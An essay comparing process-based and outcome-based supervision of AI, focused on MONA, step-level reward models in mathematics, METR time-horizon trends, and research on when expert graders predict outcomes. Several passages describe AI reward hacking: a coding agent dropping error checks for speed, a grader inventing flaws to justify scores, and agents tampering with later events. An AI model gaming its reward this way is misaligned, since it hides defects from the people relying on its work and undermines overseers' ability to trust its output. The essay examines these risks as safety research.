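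Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in the same discussion that process-based training would not be competitive in capabilities. He said this in passing and gave no argument, so it shows only what one well-informed person expects. Shah himself has said that the biggest open question is how to provide approval so that the model performs well, and he didn't think anyone had tried to answer it.

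Shah has also argued that using MONA could turn out to be a net benefit. Another commenter had doubted that companies would give anything up to protect against problems they couldn't see. Shah replied with the example of a coding AI that learns to leave out error checks because programs run faster without them. Errors turn up once the programs are in use, and the company attributes them to the difficulty of anticipating everything. If the company then tries MONA, it may notice that far fewer bugs trace back to the new agent's code and conclude that MONA produces better coding agents. However, Shah expects a company's first attempt to go badly unless researchers have already worked out how to provide good approval.

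His example relies on bugs that surface fairly soon and that engineers can trace to particular lines of code. A company that bought strategic advice from a MONA-trained AI might wait years to learn that the advice had fewer hidden defects, and even then it would struggle to tell whether good results came from the advice or from luck.

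## How do the two methods compare where outcomes are fast?

In mathematics and programming, a developer can often check within seconds whether an AI's answer is right. Researchers can therefore compare training on graders' judgments with training on results, which nobody can yet do for five-year strategies. Graders should also be most reliable in these fields, so if their judgments failed here, there would be little reason to trust them elsewhere.

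### Early experiments in mathematics

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato and colleagues trained a language model on grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. They measured how often the final answer was wrong, and how often a solution with the right answer contained a faulty step.

One version of the model learned only from final answers, by writing 96 solutions to each problem and training on those that got the answer right. Another learned to imitate solutions written by people. The two gave wrong answers about equally often, 23.5% and 22.3% of the time. But among solutions that reached the right answer, human raters found faulty steps in 19.8% of the first version's and only 11.4% of the second's. The raters disagreed a lot, so the last two figures are rough.

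The difference mostly disappeared when the researchers added a reward model, a second AI that learns to score solutions. In each version below, a reward model also picked the best of the AI's answers at test time.

| What the AI learned from | Faulty steps in correct solutions | Wrong final answers |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 12.4% | 16.6% |
| Scores from a reward model trained on final answers | 5.5% | 13.8% |
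| Human solutions, then scores from a reward model trained on step labels | 3.8% | 12.9% |
| Human solutions, then scores from a reward model trained on final answers | 3.4% | 12.7% |

The researchers were surprised to find that the reward models trained on final answers agreed more closely with human labels of the steps than with the final-answer labels used to train them. A plausible reason is that correct arithmetic is easier to recognise than a flawed solution that happens to reach the right number. The researchers warn that the result may be specific to their dataset.

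The version that used step labels is close to MONA. At each line, the AI proposed 96 continuations, the reward model picked one, and training treated that line as a complete task. This short-sighted method did about as well as scoring whole solutions. However, the people who labelled the steps could see a correct solution, so they didn't have to judge the steps before knowing the answer.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, ran a much larger comparison at OpenAI on harder competition problems. They trained a version of GPT-4 to grade solutions, using human labels for 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. They trained another grader on final answers alone, using about ten times as many solutions. Each grader then picked the best of many solutions to each test problem. The step-trained grader's choice was right 78.2% of the time, well ahead of the outcome-trained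 grader's. On more recent science and mathematics exams, the step-trained grader scored 72.9% and the outcome-trained one 63.8%, while taking the most common answer scored 61.3%.

Because the two graders had learned from different solutions, the researchers also ran a smaller, controlled test. They used the large step-trained grader in place of human labellers and trained small graders on identical sets of solutions. The graders trained on step labels did better than those trained on outcome labels at every amount of data.

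This was process-based supervision's best result in mathematics, but it came from choosing among finished answers. Lightman and colleagues deliberately didn't train the answering model on the grader's scores. Selection is also a less demanding test of a grader than training, because it never teaches an AI to exploit the grader's mistakes. Outcomes also helped to produce the labels. The researchers mostly sent labellers convincing solutions with wrong final answers, and a screenshot of the labelling page shows the correct answer beside the problem.

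### DeepSeek-R1 and the turn to final answers

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning without grading its reasoning. The model wrote 16 answers to each question. Simple rules checked whether a mathematical answer was correct or a program passed its tests, and also rewarded answers that followed the required format. The training algorithm then reinforced answers that scored above the average for their question. On a 2024 American high-school mathematics competition, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. It also learned to check its own work and try other approaches, although nobody had rewarded it for doing so.

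DeepSeek had tried step-level reward models and gave three reasons for dropping them:

- It is hard to define what counts as one step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. AI labels may not be good enough, and human labels are too expensive to collect at scale.
- A reward model invites reward hacking, and retraining it takes more computing power and complicates the whole process.

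The company agreed that such models are good at choosing among finished answers, as Lightman and colleagues had found, but didn't think they were worth the resources they required in large-scale training. The labelling problem also remains. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) describes precise step labels as difficult to obtain, and argues that researchers should evaluate step-level graders by how well an AI learns from them.

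DeepSeek also suspected that making a model reason as people do would stop it from finding better ways to reason, much as a Go teacher would have discouraged Move 37. But the reasoning of the model trained without this constraint was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. When the researchers rewarded a later version for keeping to one language, its reasoning became easier to follow, but its performance fell slightly.

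DeepSeek's experience is evidence against marking every line of an AI's reasoning, but it is weaker evidence against MONA. A model does nothing in the outside world while it works on a mathematics problem, so a developer using MONA could treat the whole solution as one step and use the correctness of the answer as the immediate reward.

Even a modest delay in checking results limited DeepSeek's use of reinforcement learning. Software engineering tasks took so long to evaluate that large-scale training on them was inefficient, so the company did little of it. R1 fixed 49.2% of the bugs in a standard test, compared with 42.0% for DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model built on the same base. In the mathematics competition, where checking was quick, the score rose from 39.2% to 79.8%.

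### A theorem about totals and steps

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that learning from outcomes often doesn't require far more data than learning from steps. Many researchers had assumed it did, because a single verdict on a long piece of work doesn't show which steps deserved the credit.

Suppose a developer has records of n completed tasks, each with H steps, all collected by an AI that behaved in one fixed way. Process data would list the true reward for every step, whereas outcome data gives only the total for each task. Jia and colleagues look for the step rewards whose sums best match the observed totals, and then train on those estimates as if someone had measured them. Their theorem limits the error in predicting how well any new way of behaving would do. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most of order

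H^(3/2) · √(C · log(|R|/δ) / n).

Here |R| is the number of candidate reward functions, and C measures how well the data covers the new behaviour. C is the largest value, over all actions in all situations, of how often the new behaviour produces the action divided by how often the old one did. Because H is raised only to a fixed power, the extra data needed to learn from totals rather than steps grows at most polynomially, not exponentially, with the length of the task.

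For example, suppose a task consists of ten yes-or-no choices, the choices in the data were made by coin flips, and the new behaviour is always to choose yes. Each yes appears in half the records, so C is 2. But all ten appear together in only one record out of 1,024, and earlier analyses relied on that ratio, which is much worse.

Jia and colleagues avoid it by showing that the totals reveal errors in the estimates for individual steps. An estimate that is too high for the early steps and too low for the later ones can still give the right total. But if many beginnings lead to the same situation, and many endings follow from it, errors that cancel in one combination will show up in another.

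This argument assumes that the current situation contains everything about the past that matters. If the AI has to remember all its earlier choices, then nine yeses in a row counts as a separate situation, and C goes back up to 1,024. Jia and colleagues note that this happens when a language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, because its situation includes everything it has written so far. Corporate strategy probably has the same problem, since the value of a move often depends on a firm's whole history.

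The theorem also assumes that the true reward function is among the candidates and that the data includes the relevant actions. If no firm in the records ever left a market, C is infinite for any strategy that involves leaving one. The theorem covers learning from existing records, whereas Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, studied an AI that has to gather its own data. They constructed a two-step problem in which the number of outcomes needed grows exponentially with the number of features that determine the reward. With step rewards, the number needed grows only with about the square of the number of features.

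The formula gives no guarantee when there are no outcomes (n = 0) and a useless one when n is small. In the example of ten coin flips, with 1,000 candidate reward functions, 95% confidence and a total reward between 0 and 1, the largest possible error is 1. Ignoring constant factors, the bound falls below that only after about 20,000 outcomes, and it reaches 0.1 after about 2 million. A real system may learn from far fewer, because the theorem covers the worst case, but it still needs some.

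In the theorem, "process supervision" means seeing the true reward for each step, which in a business would be like knowing how much profit each decision had added. The theorem shows that a competitor with plenty of outcomes loses little by seeing only the total reward. It doesn't show that one can learn as much from outcomes as from a grader's forecasts, which are available at once but may be wrong.

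### Step rewards computed from outcomes

Many systems that reward each step are still outcome-based, because they calculate the step rewards from results. A simple way to do this is to replay the task. Suppose an AI finishes a mathematics problem correctly in 40% of attempts that start after line four, but in 60% of those that start after a particular line five. That line earns 0.2, the increase in the chance of success. Jia and colleagues prove that rewards of this kind lead to the same best behaviour as the original outcome, whereas using the raw 60% as the reward can lead to worse behaviour. But replaying requires restarting the task many times from the same point, which a developer can do with a mathematics problem but not with a product launch.

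Other methods don't need replays. PRIME trains a model to tell right answers from wrong ones and splits its score for a whole answer into contributions from the individual tokens. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) notes that PRIME works only when an outcome is simply a success or a failure, and proposes learning from comparisons between whole attempts instead. Its step reward is proportional to

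log(probability of the action under a model trained on those comparisons / its probability under the AI's previous version).

An action that is more typical of successful attempts thus earns a positive reward. Hindsight credit assignment similarly credits an action according to how much more likely the action looks once the result is known.

These methods work well in mathematics. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) reports that adding step labels did not further improve such a model trained on 33,000 problems with eight solutions each. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a small model learned to find faulty steps better than a step-level grader many times its size, using only 3,200 solutions marked right or wrong. The worst-case bound suggests that far more outcomes would be needed, but the model already knew a lot of mathematics,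 and faulty steps in mathematics usually lead to wrong answers.

*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) includes methods that compute step rewards from results, so a buyer or regulator can't tell from the name "process reward model" alone which kind of training a developer used. The difference matters for safety because these rewards bring back the incentive that MONA removes. The methods also need outcomes to work, so they don't solve the shortage of results in slow fields.

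### Proofs and open-ended answers

A mathematical proof has no final answer to look up, so someone has to judge whether the argument works. This makes proofs the part of mathematics most like fields where outcomes are slow. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to write proofs, using a grader's judgments of them as the reward.

The researchers collected 17,503 competition problems and had an earlier model write proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of these: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The researchers then trained an AI grader to reproduce the scores. The grader could have received full reward by guessing the right score and inventing flaws to justify it, so they trained another model to check whether the flaws were real. The checking model's average quality score for the grader's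 critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

The proof-writing model then learned from the grader's scores. It also had to assess its own proof, and 24% of its reward came from that assessment, so it gained by admitting mistakes. As its proofs improved, their flaws became harder to find. The researchers therefore had the grader examine each new proof many times and kept only the objections that the checks confirmed. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced all human labelling.

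The final model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs, so the model hadn't merely learned to get high marks from its AI grader.

This is strong evidence that training on judgments can produce excellent work. But everything that makes a proof valid is on the page, so a careful expert can find a flaw without waiting for anything to happen, and the grader's score is almost the outcome itself. A business plan, by contrast, can have no visible flaws and still fail because customers don't want the product.

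Developers also use rubrics to grade open-ended answers. For a medical question, the rubric might give points for mentioning a drug interaction and deduct points for false reassurance. An AI grader checks each item, and the total becomes the reward. This breaks a vague judgment into smaller ones that are easier to make consistently, but the rubric's author still has to know in advance what a good answer contains.

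For general questions, DeepSeek trained R1 with a less specific kind of judgment. It used a reward model that had learned to predict which of two answers an AI judge would prefer, based on 66,000 pairs. R1's score on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended answers, rose from 75.6 to 92.3 in the final stage of training. But an AI model judges that test too, so the gain may partly reflect preferences that AI judges share. DeepSeek used these rewards only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 training steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

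### The pace on checkable tasks

A developer that stopped using results to supervise AI where they are quick and reliable would be competing with very fast progress. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. On METR's original set of tasks, the horizon doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report by *MIT Technology Review*. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added tasks that take people far longer and found that some abilities are still growing exponentially.

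The growth rate of the time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a researcher writing as ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter.

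This pace gives a rough way to express lost competitiveness in months. If time horizons double every four months, a safer training method that halved an AI's time horizon would put the AI's developer about four months behind, and one that cut it to a tenth would put them about 13 months behind. Nobody knows the figure for MONA, but long software tasks would be good for measuring it, since an agent takes many actions before the final check.

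Progress may be slower where answers are hard to check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that progress sped up around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, but warns that this may not hold outside fields like programming and mathematics. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, a task that calls for judgment, and its staff found none of the tests useful.

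METR compared finished models, so those results don't show which training method is better for such work. They do suggest that training on quick results hasn't yet given outcome-trained AI the same lead on tasks that require judgment that it has in code. METR also had models score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people, which is a reason to be cautious about AI graders.

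## When can expert judgment be trusted before outcomes are known?

Where answers are hard to check, a developer could use human experts instead of AI models as graders. But even experienced, confident experts can be wrong. Psychologists have studied for decades when expert judgment predicts outcomes. In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler describe a consensus since the 1990s that real expertise in decision-making exists but develops only under certain conditions.

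The best-known account of those conditions is *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009), written by two psychologists who had expected to disagree. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career running experiments that exposed flaws in people's intuitions, while Gary Klein had studied professionals whose intuitions were impressively good. They found that they agreed on most of the important points.

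### Two conditions for skilled intuition

Kahneman and Klein treat skilled intuition as a form of recognition. The expert recognizes a pattern she has met before, often without knowing what in the situation prompted her. This works only if the environment contains valid cues, which are signs with a stable relationship to what happens next, and the expert has had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them.

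Firefighting meets both conditions. There are probably early signs that a burning building will collapse, and a commander soon finds out whether he read them correctly. Klein found that experienced commanders usually thought of a single plan, imagined how it would play out, and changed it only if they saw a problem. Nurses in intensive care units for newborns could detect dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Chess masters need about a decade of serious play to learn the estimated 50,000 to 100,000 patterns they recognise.

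Picking stocks fails the first condition. If public information reliably showed which shares would rise, their prices would already reflect it. Long-range political forecasting also seems to fail it. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that highly educated experts predicted distant political events no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein attribute this to the environment rather than the experts. They argue that the 20th century would have been very different if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, but that nobody could have known how.

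An environment can have valid cues even when luck plays a large part. Good poker players lose many hands, but their skill improves their odds. Sensible business plans often fail too, but that doesn't prove that nobody can judge them.

A grader can't tell from her own confidence whether she has skill. As a psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he knew who would do well. Results from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, but his certainty remained. Confidence often depends on how well the evidence fits together rather than on its quality. A grader may therefore feel confident about an AI's plan because it is coherent, even if she has little good evidence that it will work.

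### Kind and wicked environments

The psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguished kind environments, where feedback is accurate and reliable, from wicked ones, where it is missing or misleading. His example of a kind environment is weather forecasting, according to Learning Spy's *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015).

Robin Hogarth's most striking example of a wicked environment, which Kahneman and Klein retell, is an early 20th-century physician who often had hunches that particular patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, but he didn't wash his hands. His hunches kept coming true because he was spreading the disease.

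Companies can make the same mistake less dramatically. A committee that approves a plan also gives it money and good staff, which makes it more likely to succeed. The committee never learns how the plans it rejected would have done. Its members could watch the plans they approved succeed for years and learn very little about their own judgment.

### An unpredictable world or an inconsistent judge?

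A grader may predict outcomes badly because the world is unpredictable, because she weighs the evidence wrongly, or because she judges similar cases differently from one day to the next. Psychologists separate these causes with the lens model, which goes back to Egon Brunswik's work in the 1950s. A researcher lists the cues available to the judge, such as a firm's cash reserves and the size of its market, and fits two linear formulas to them. One predicts the outcome from the cues, and the other predicts the judge's own marks. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, set out the resulting equation:

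r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)

- **r** is the judge's predictive validity.
- **Re** is the correlation between the outcome formula's predictions and the actual outcomes. It is low if the cues say little about what will happen.
- **Rs** is the correlation between the judge formula's predictions and her actual marks. It is low if she applies her own rules inconsistently.
- **G** is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. It equals 1 if she gives the cues the same relative weights as the world does.
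- **C** is the correlation between the two formulas' errors. It is positive if she notices something useful that the formulas miss, such as a cue that isn't on the list.

Two graders can have the same predictive validity for very different reasons. In this invented example, C is 0, so only the first part of the equation matters.

| | Grader of corporate strategies | Grader of engineering designs |
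|---|---|---|
| Weighs cues correctly (G) | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Predictability of outcomes (Re) | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Consistency (Rs) | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Predictive validity (r) | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Validity if she were perfectly consistent | 0.36 | 0.72 |

Making both graders consistent would greatly improve the engineering grader's judgments but only slightly improve the strategy grader's. If the strategy grader also noticed things that the formulas missed, so that C was 0.2, the second part of the equation would add 0.2 × 0.92 × 0.6 = 0.11 to her validity of 0.29. A low Re means that outcomes are hard to predict from the listed cues with a linear formula, but someone with better information might still predict them well.

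Karelaia and Hogarth gathered results from 259 judgment tasks in 78 papers, covering almost 320,000 judgments. Predictive validity averaged 0.55, while G averaged 0.81, Re 0.79, Rs 0.80 and C 0.05. *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), the journal version, covers 249 tasks from 86 papers and also describes people's performance as fairly good on average. A later review, *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, objects that such work did not properly correct for measurement error and other flaws in the original studies.

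An average validity of 0.55 is probably too optimistic for slow fields, because most of the tasks were laboratory exercises with highly predictable outcomes. If predictability (Re) were 0.3 and everything else stayed at its average, validity would be only about 0.22. Consistency might also fall, because judges in the studies done outside laboratories tended to be less consistent when the environment was less predictable. After allowing for differences between tasks, Karelaia and Hogarth found that experts were more consistent than novices but no more accurate.

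### Simple formulas against experts

Simple formulas often predict outcomes better than experts do. Kahneman and Klein cite a review by Grove and colleagues (2000) of 136 studies, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine, that compared the two on questions such as how long a psychiatric patient would stay in hospital. The formulas did better in 63 studies, the experts did better in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference.

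Formulas have the advantage over experts when cues are weak, because statistical analysis can detect faint patterns and a formula applies them the same way every time. Kahneman and Klein don't think the experts were overlooking obvious clues, since people usually find strong cues when feedback is quick.

Building such a formula, however, requires a reliable measure of the outcome and many similar cases, in conditions that aren't about to change. Banks have these for personal loans, where formulas have largely replaced loan officers even though a loan can take years to go bad. A company choosing between five-year strategies has few comparable cases, and the market may have changed by the time the results are known.

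A formula that imitates an expert's judgments can be built without knowing any outcomes. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to diagnose patients as psychotic or neurotic from the results of a personality test. For each clinician, he built a statistical model that predicted the clinician's diagnoses, then tested it on new cases. The models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because they weighed the evidence as the clinician did but more consistently. Karelaia and Hogarth estimate that replacing judges with such models would raise average validity from 0.55 to 0.64.

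This is encouraging for AI graders, because a model trained to predict an expert's marks may likewise learn her general approach without her inconsistency. But it will also learn to weigh cues wrongly wherever she does, and it may miss things she notices but it can't represent.

### Graders need feedback too

A grader can become more consistent without seeing any results, but she usually needs results, her own or someone else's, to find out whether she is weighing the right things. This is a serious problem for process-based supervision in slow fields, because graders there have had few outcomes to learn from, just as an AI trained on outcomes would.

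Suppose a strategist makes one major decision a year and learns the result five years later. After a 20-year career, she knows how 15 of her decisions turned out. Suppose also that some feature of a plan predicts success, with a correlation of 0.2. If the data follow normal distributions, about one strategist in four would find that in her own 15 cases, plans with more of this feature had done worse. With 200 cases, which is as many patients as a nurse might see in a few months, fewer than one person in 100 would be misled this way.

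Kahneman and Klein write that finance professionals, psychotherapists and intelligence analysts get feedback on their long-term judgments that is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". All three problems affect strategy and policy. Even when a result arrives, it may be unclear whether the decision caused it.

Slow outcomes therefore don't automatically favour process-based supervision. How well expert judgment predicts outcomes has to be measured in each field, and it may be different for research than for business plans and public policy.

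### Other ways to become a good grader

A grader might learn from the parts of a slow task whose outcomes are known sooner. A five-year strategy contains cost estimates, sales forecasts for the next quarter and guesses about how a rival will respond, all of which can be checked much sooner than the strategy as a whole. *Bringing probability judgments into policy debates via forecasting tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic, 2017) reports that forecasters become more accurate with practice, even on complex, one-off events.

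But someone can be good at one part of a job and not at others. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the norm. A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a firm will sell its products, but not at judging whether its shares are cheap. An auditor may be reliable at assessing unpaid invoices but much less reliable at spotting signs of fraud. Success with short-term questions can also make people overconfident about long-term ones. A developer could ask graders to mark only the parts they have learned to judge, but then someone else must decide whether the parts together make a good plan.

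Graders can also be taught what others have learned. After researchers worked out which signs the nurses were using, they created a course that taught those signs to new nurses, who no longer had to discover them case by case. Karelaia and Hogarth's results suggest that this kind of teaching can work better than experience. People learned most when they were told how the cues were related to the outcomes, and there was no evidence that seeing the outcomes of their own judgments helped. One careful study of past results could therefore improve many graders, but someone must first have collected those results, and the study goes out of date if the field changes.

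A grader can catch some mistakes in a plan before there are any results. She can check whether its sums are right, whether its assumptions contradict each other, and whether it spends more money than the company has. She may also recognise a good idea that she couldn't have found herself. Kahneman and Klein note that the best chess players see patterns that other grandmasters miss, but that the others can recognise a sound idea when someone leads them through it. Chess players can check the idea by working through the moves, whereas several business plans may pass every logical check, and a grader can't tell by logic which of them customers will like.

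Klein's premortem helps people find weaknesses that aren't logical errors. A team imagines that its plan has already failed disastrously, and each member spends two minutes writing down reasons why. People think of more criticisms when they treat the failure as certain, and the exercise makes it easier to voice doubts about a plan the organisation is committed to. Someone still has to judge how serious the criticisms are.

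Structured scoring, in which a grader scores each feature of a plan separately, mainly improves consistency. Nobody can estimate the best weights without outcome data, but equal weights are often a good default, according to Karelaia and Hogarth. The developer then only needs to know which features matter and whether each is good or bad. That may be fairly obvious for a feature like cash reserves and much less so for a plan's boldness.

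Averaging several independent judges removes errors that they don't share. If each judge has validity r, and the judgments of any two of them correlate at q, the average of k judges has a validity of

r·√(k / (1 + (k − 1)q)).

If r is 0.3 and q is 0.5, five judges together reach 0.39, and even an unlimited number would reach only 0.42. Copies of one AI model agree with each other much more than different people do. If q is 0.9 and r is still 0.3, an unlimited number of copies would reach only 0.32. Atanasov (2020) cites evidence that weighting forecasters by their past performance improves the group's accuracy. A developer could likewise give more weight to the better judges, but would need outcomes to identify them.

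### Why seeing the result can make judgment worse

Graders who see results tend to give them too much weight. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions and asked them to rate the quality of the thinking from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decided to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. Although the physician knew the same facts in both versions, the students rated the decision 0.85 on average when they read that the operation had succeeded and −0.05 when they read that the man had died.

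In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated this experiment with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. Ratings after success and failure differed by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations across cases in which either the patient or the physician had made the decision. Among people who said that outcomes shouldn't count, the ratings still differed by 0.64 standard deviations.

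Outcomes provide some information about the quality of a decision. Baron and Hershey point out that a bad result may suggest the decision-maker ignored something the evaluator can't see, and that results from many similar decisions show the true odds. A single result is much less informative. Suppose sound plans succeed 60% of the time and unsound ones 40%. A judge who calls a plan sound if it succeeds and unsound if it fails will be wrong 40% of the time. If she could see the results of 100 similar plans and judged them by whether most succeeded, she would be wrong less than 3% of the time.

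A grader who marks a step before anyone knows the result can't be swayed by it. In a field with few outcomes, hiding them from her removes the AI's incentive to tamper with later events and may also make her marks fairer. She loses a chance to learn, but a single result would have taught her little.

### Rewarding people for process or results

Organisations face a similar choice when deciding how to hold staff accountable. In *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, Tetlock and Mellers (2011) observe that people blame intelligence agencies for failing to predict events that may have been unpredictable. Judging analysts by their methods would be fairer, but it might encourage them to follow rules even when the rules don't fit. In *Accountability Systems and Group Norms*, Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017) describe two dangers in a changing environment: sticking too closely to the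 rules and straying too far from them.

Accountability of either kind may do little to improve judgment when outcomes depend mostly on luck. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017) reports a series of studies in which holding people accountable generally didn't improve their judgments on highly random or politically charged tasks, and sometimes made them worse.

The closest human parallel to the choice between process-based and outcome-based training is a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, sponsored in 2014 and 2015. Over ten months, 1,850 people could forecast up to 137 events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. The organisers gave the main groups the same training and randomly assigned them to be scored only on accuracy, only on process, or equally on both.

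Half of the process score measured habits that had correlated with accuracy over the previous three years, such as updating forecasts often. For the other half, independent raters judged how useful each forecaster's written reasoning was and how well it applied the training. So these graders had a much better idea of what works than most graders of corporate strategy could have.

The organisers measured errors with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened. It runs from 0 (perfect) to 2. Someone who gives a 75% chance to an event that then happens scores 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125. When the organisers averaged the forecasts within each group, the outcome group scored 0.28, the mixed group 0.30 and the process group 0.33.

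The difference was smaller for individual forecasters. The outcome and process groups were about equally accurate on early questions, but the outcome group was more accurate on later ones. Its members had been receiving accuracy scores about three times a month, so they had far more chances to adjust than a strategist waiting five years for a result. The process group could also see how the questions had turned out, but it wasn't rewarded for accuracy.

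Forecasters who reported using the recommended methods more often were more accurate in every group, but rewarding people for good process made them no more accurate than rewarding them for results. It did make them more persuasive, as readers changed their own forecasts 10.6% of the times they saw an explanation from the process group, compared with 8.2% for the outcome group. These changes improved readers' accuracy no more than the changes that followed the outcome group's explanations.

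## Do judgments of research predict how it turns out?

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested whether AI-generated ideas lead to better research than human ones. They recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas that reviewers had already scored. Comparing those scores with later reviews of the finished projects also gives some evidence on whether experts can recognise a good idea before anyone has tried it. All the ideas concerned new ways of prompting language models. Human experts had written 19, and an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24. Each researcher chose some topics, received a random idea from among them, spent about 100 hours on it and wrote a four-page paper. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code without knowing whether a person or the AI had written each idea.

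| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas before | Human ideas after | AI ideas before | AI ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Before anyone carried out the ideas, reviewers clearly preferred the AI ideas to the human ones. Afterwards, the AI ideas' effectiveness scores fell by 1.88 points, while the human ideas' fell by only 0.05. The human ideas now scored higher on all four measures, although these differences could be due to chance. An AI trained on the first scores would have learned to produce ideas that reviewers rated more highly in advance but that worked no better in practice.

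Within each group, the early scores were also of little use for picking out the best ideas. The correlation between early and later scores for effectiveness was 0.17 among AI ideas and 0.02 among human ideas. For excitement, it was −0.32 among AI ideas and 0.21 among human ideas.

These correlations are very uncertain. With 24 ideas, a correlation of −0.32 has a 95% interval of about −0.64 to 0.10, and one of 0.17 has an interval of about −0.25 to 0.54. So the reviewers may have been unable to predict effectiveness, or they may have been about as good as the average judge in Karelaia and Hogarth's collection. The "outcome" was also only the opinion of four or five reviewers about a short paper. If half the variation in the scores at each stage reflected real differences between ideas and the rest was noise, a true correlation of 0.4 would look like 0.2. The fall in the AI ideas' average scores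 is much stronger evidence, because most of this noise averages out.

The reviewers' comments suggest why the AI ideas' scores fell. In the first round, reviewers often assumed that a method would work. One thought an AI idea would deserve a place at any conference if the experiments succeeded, but added that they might easily fail. In the second round, reviewers could see the results, and also noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements that hardly anyone had mentioned before. Some AI plans were also impractical. Six called for people to rate the results, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money, but leaving those six out barely changed the size of the fall.

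In another study, experts asked which of two AI methods would perform better were right only 48.9% of the time. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) also compared rewrites of research ideas with the originals, which researchers had carried out. A judge who read only the final text preferred the rewrite in 10 of 26 pairs, and letting the judge look up other papers didn't prevent this. Nobody tested the rewrites, so some may really have been better.

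### What grant scores predict

Grant reviewers do a similar job on a much larger scale. *Gender and disciplinary differences in grant proposal peer review* points out that grant reviewers must forecast what a project will achieve, whereas journal reviewers judge completed work.

The largest body of data comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which gives each application a percentile based on its panel's scores, with 0 the best. One analysis covered more than 130,000 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. According to *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, grants with scores one standard deviation worse had 15% fewer citations, 19% fewer high-impact publications and 14% fewer follow-up patents. These figures control for the applicants' earlier publications, grants and institutions, so the panels apparently saw something in the proposals that wasn't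 on the applicants' CVs.

In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the 102,740 grants with percentiles of 20 or better, because the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Percentiles explained only 0.78% of the variation in citations, a correlation of about 0.09. A judge whose scores correlated this weakly with citations would pick the more cited of two grants 53% of the time. Grants in the top two percentiles received significantly more citations than the rest, but the scores barely separated the others. Of the grants with a perfect percentile of 0, 17% received no citations.

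The two analyses describe an effect of about the same size, though they sound contradictory. The average grant in the full dataset earned 291 citations, so 15% is about 44 citations. The standard deviation was 574 citations, so that difference is only 0.08 standard deviations. A 15% difference would matter to a funder that awards thousands of grants, but it is almost invisible in any one comparison.

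Neither analysis includes the applications that the NIH turned down, so range restriction affects both. The table below gives the correlation an analyst would see after keeping only the best-scoring applications, assuming that scores and outcomes are normally distributed.

| Correlation across all applications | Among the top half | Among the top fifth | Among the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
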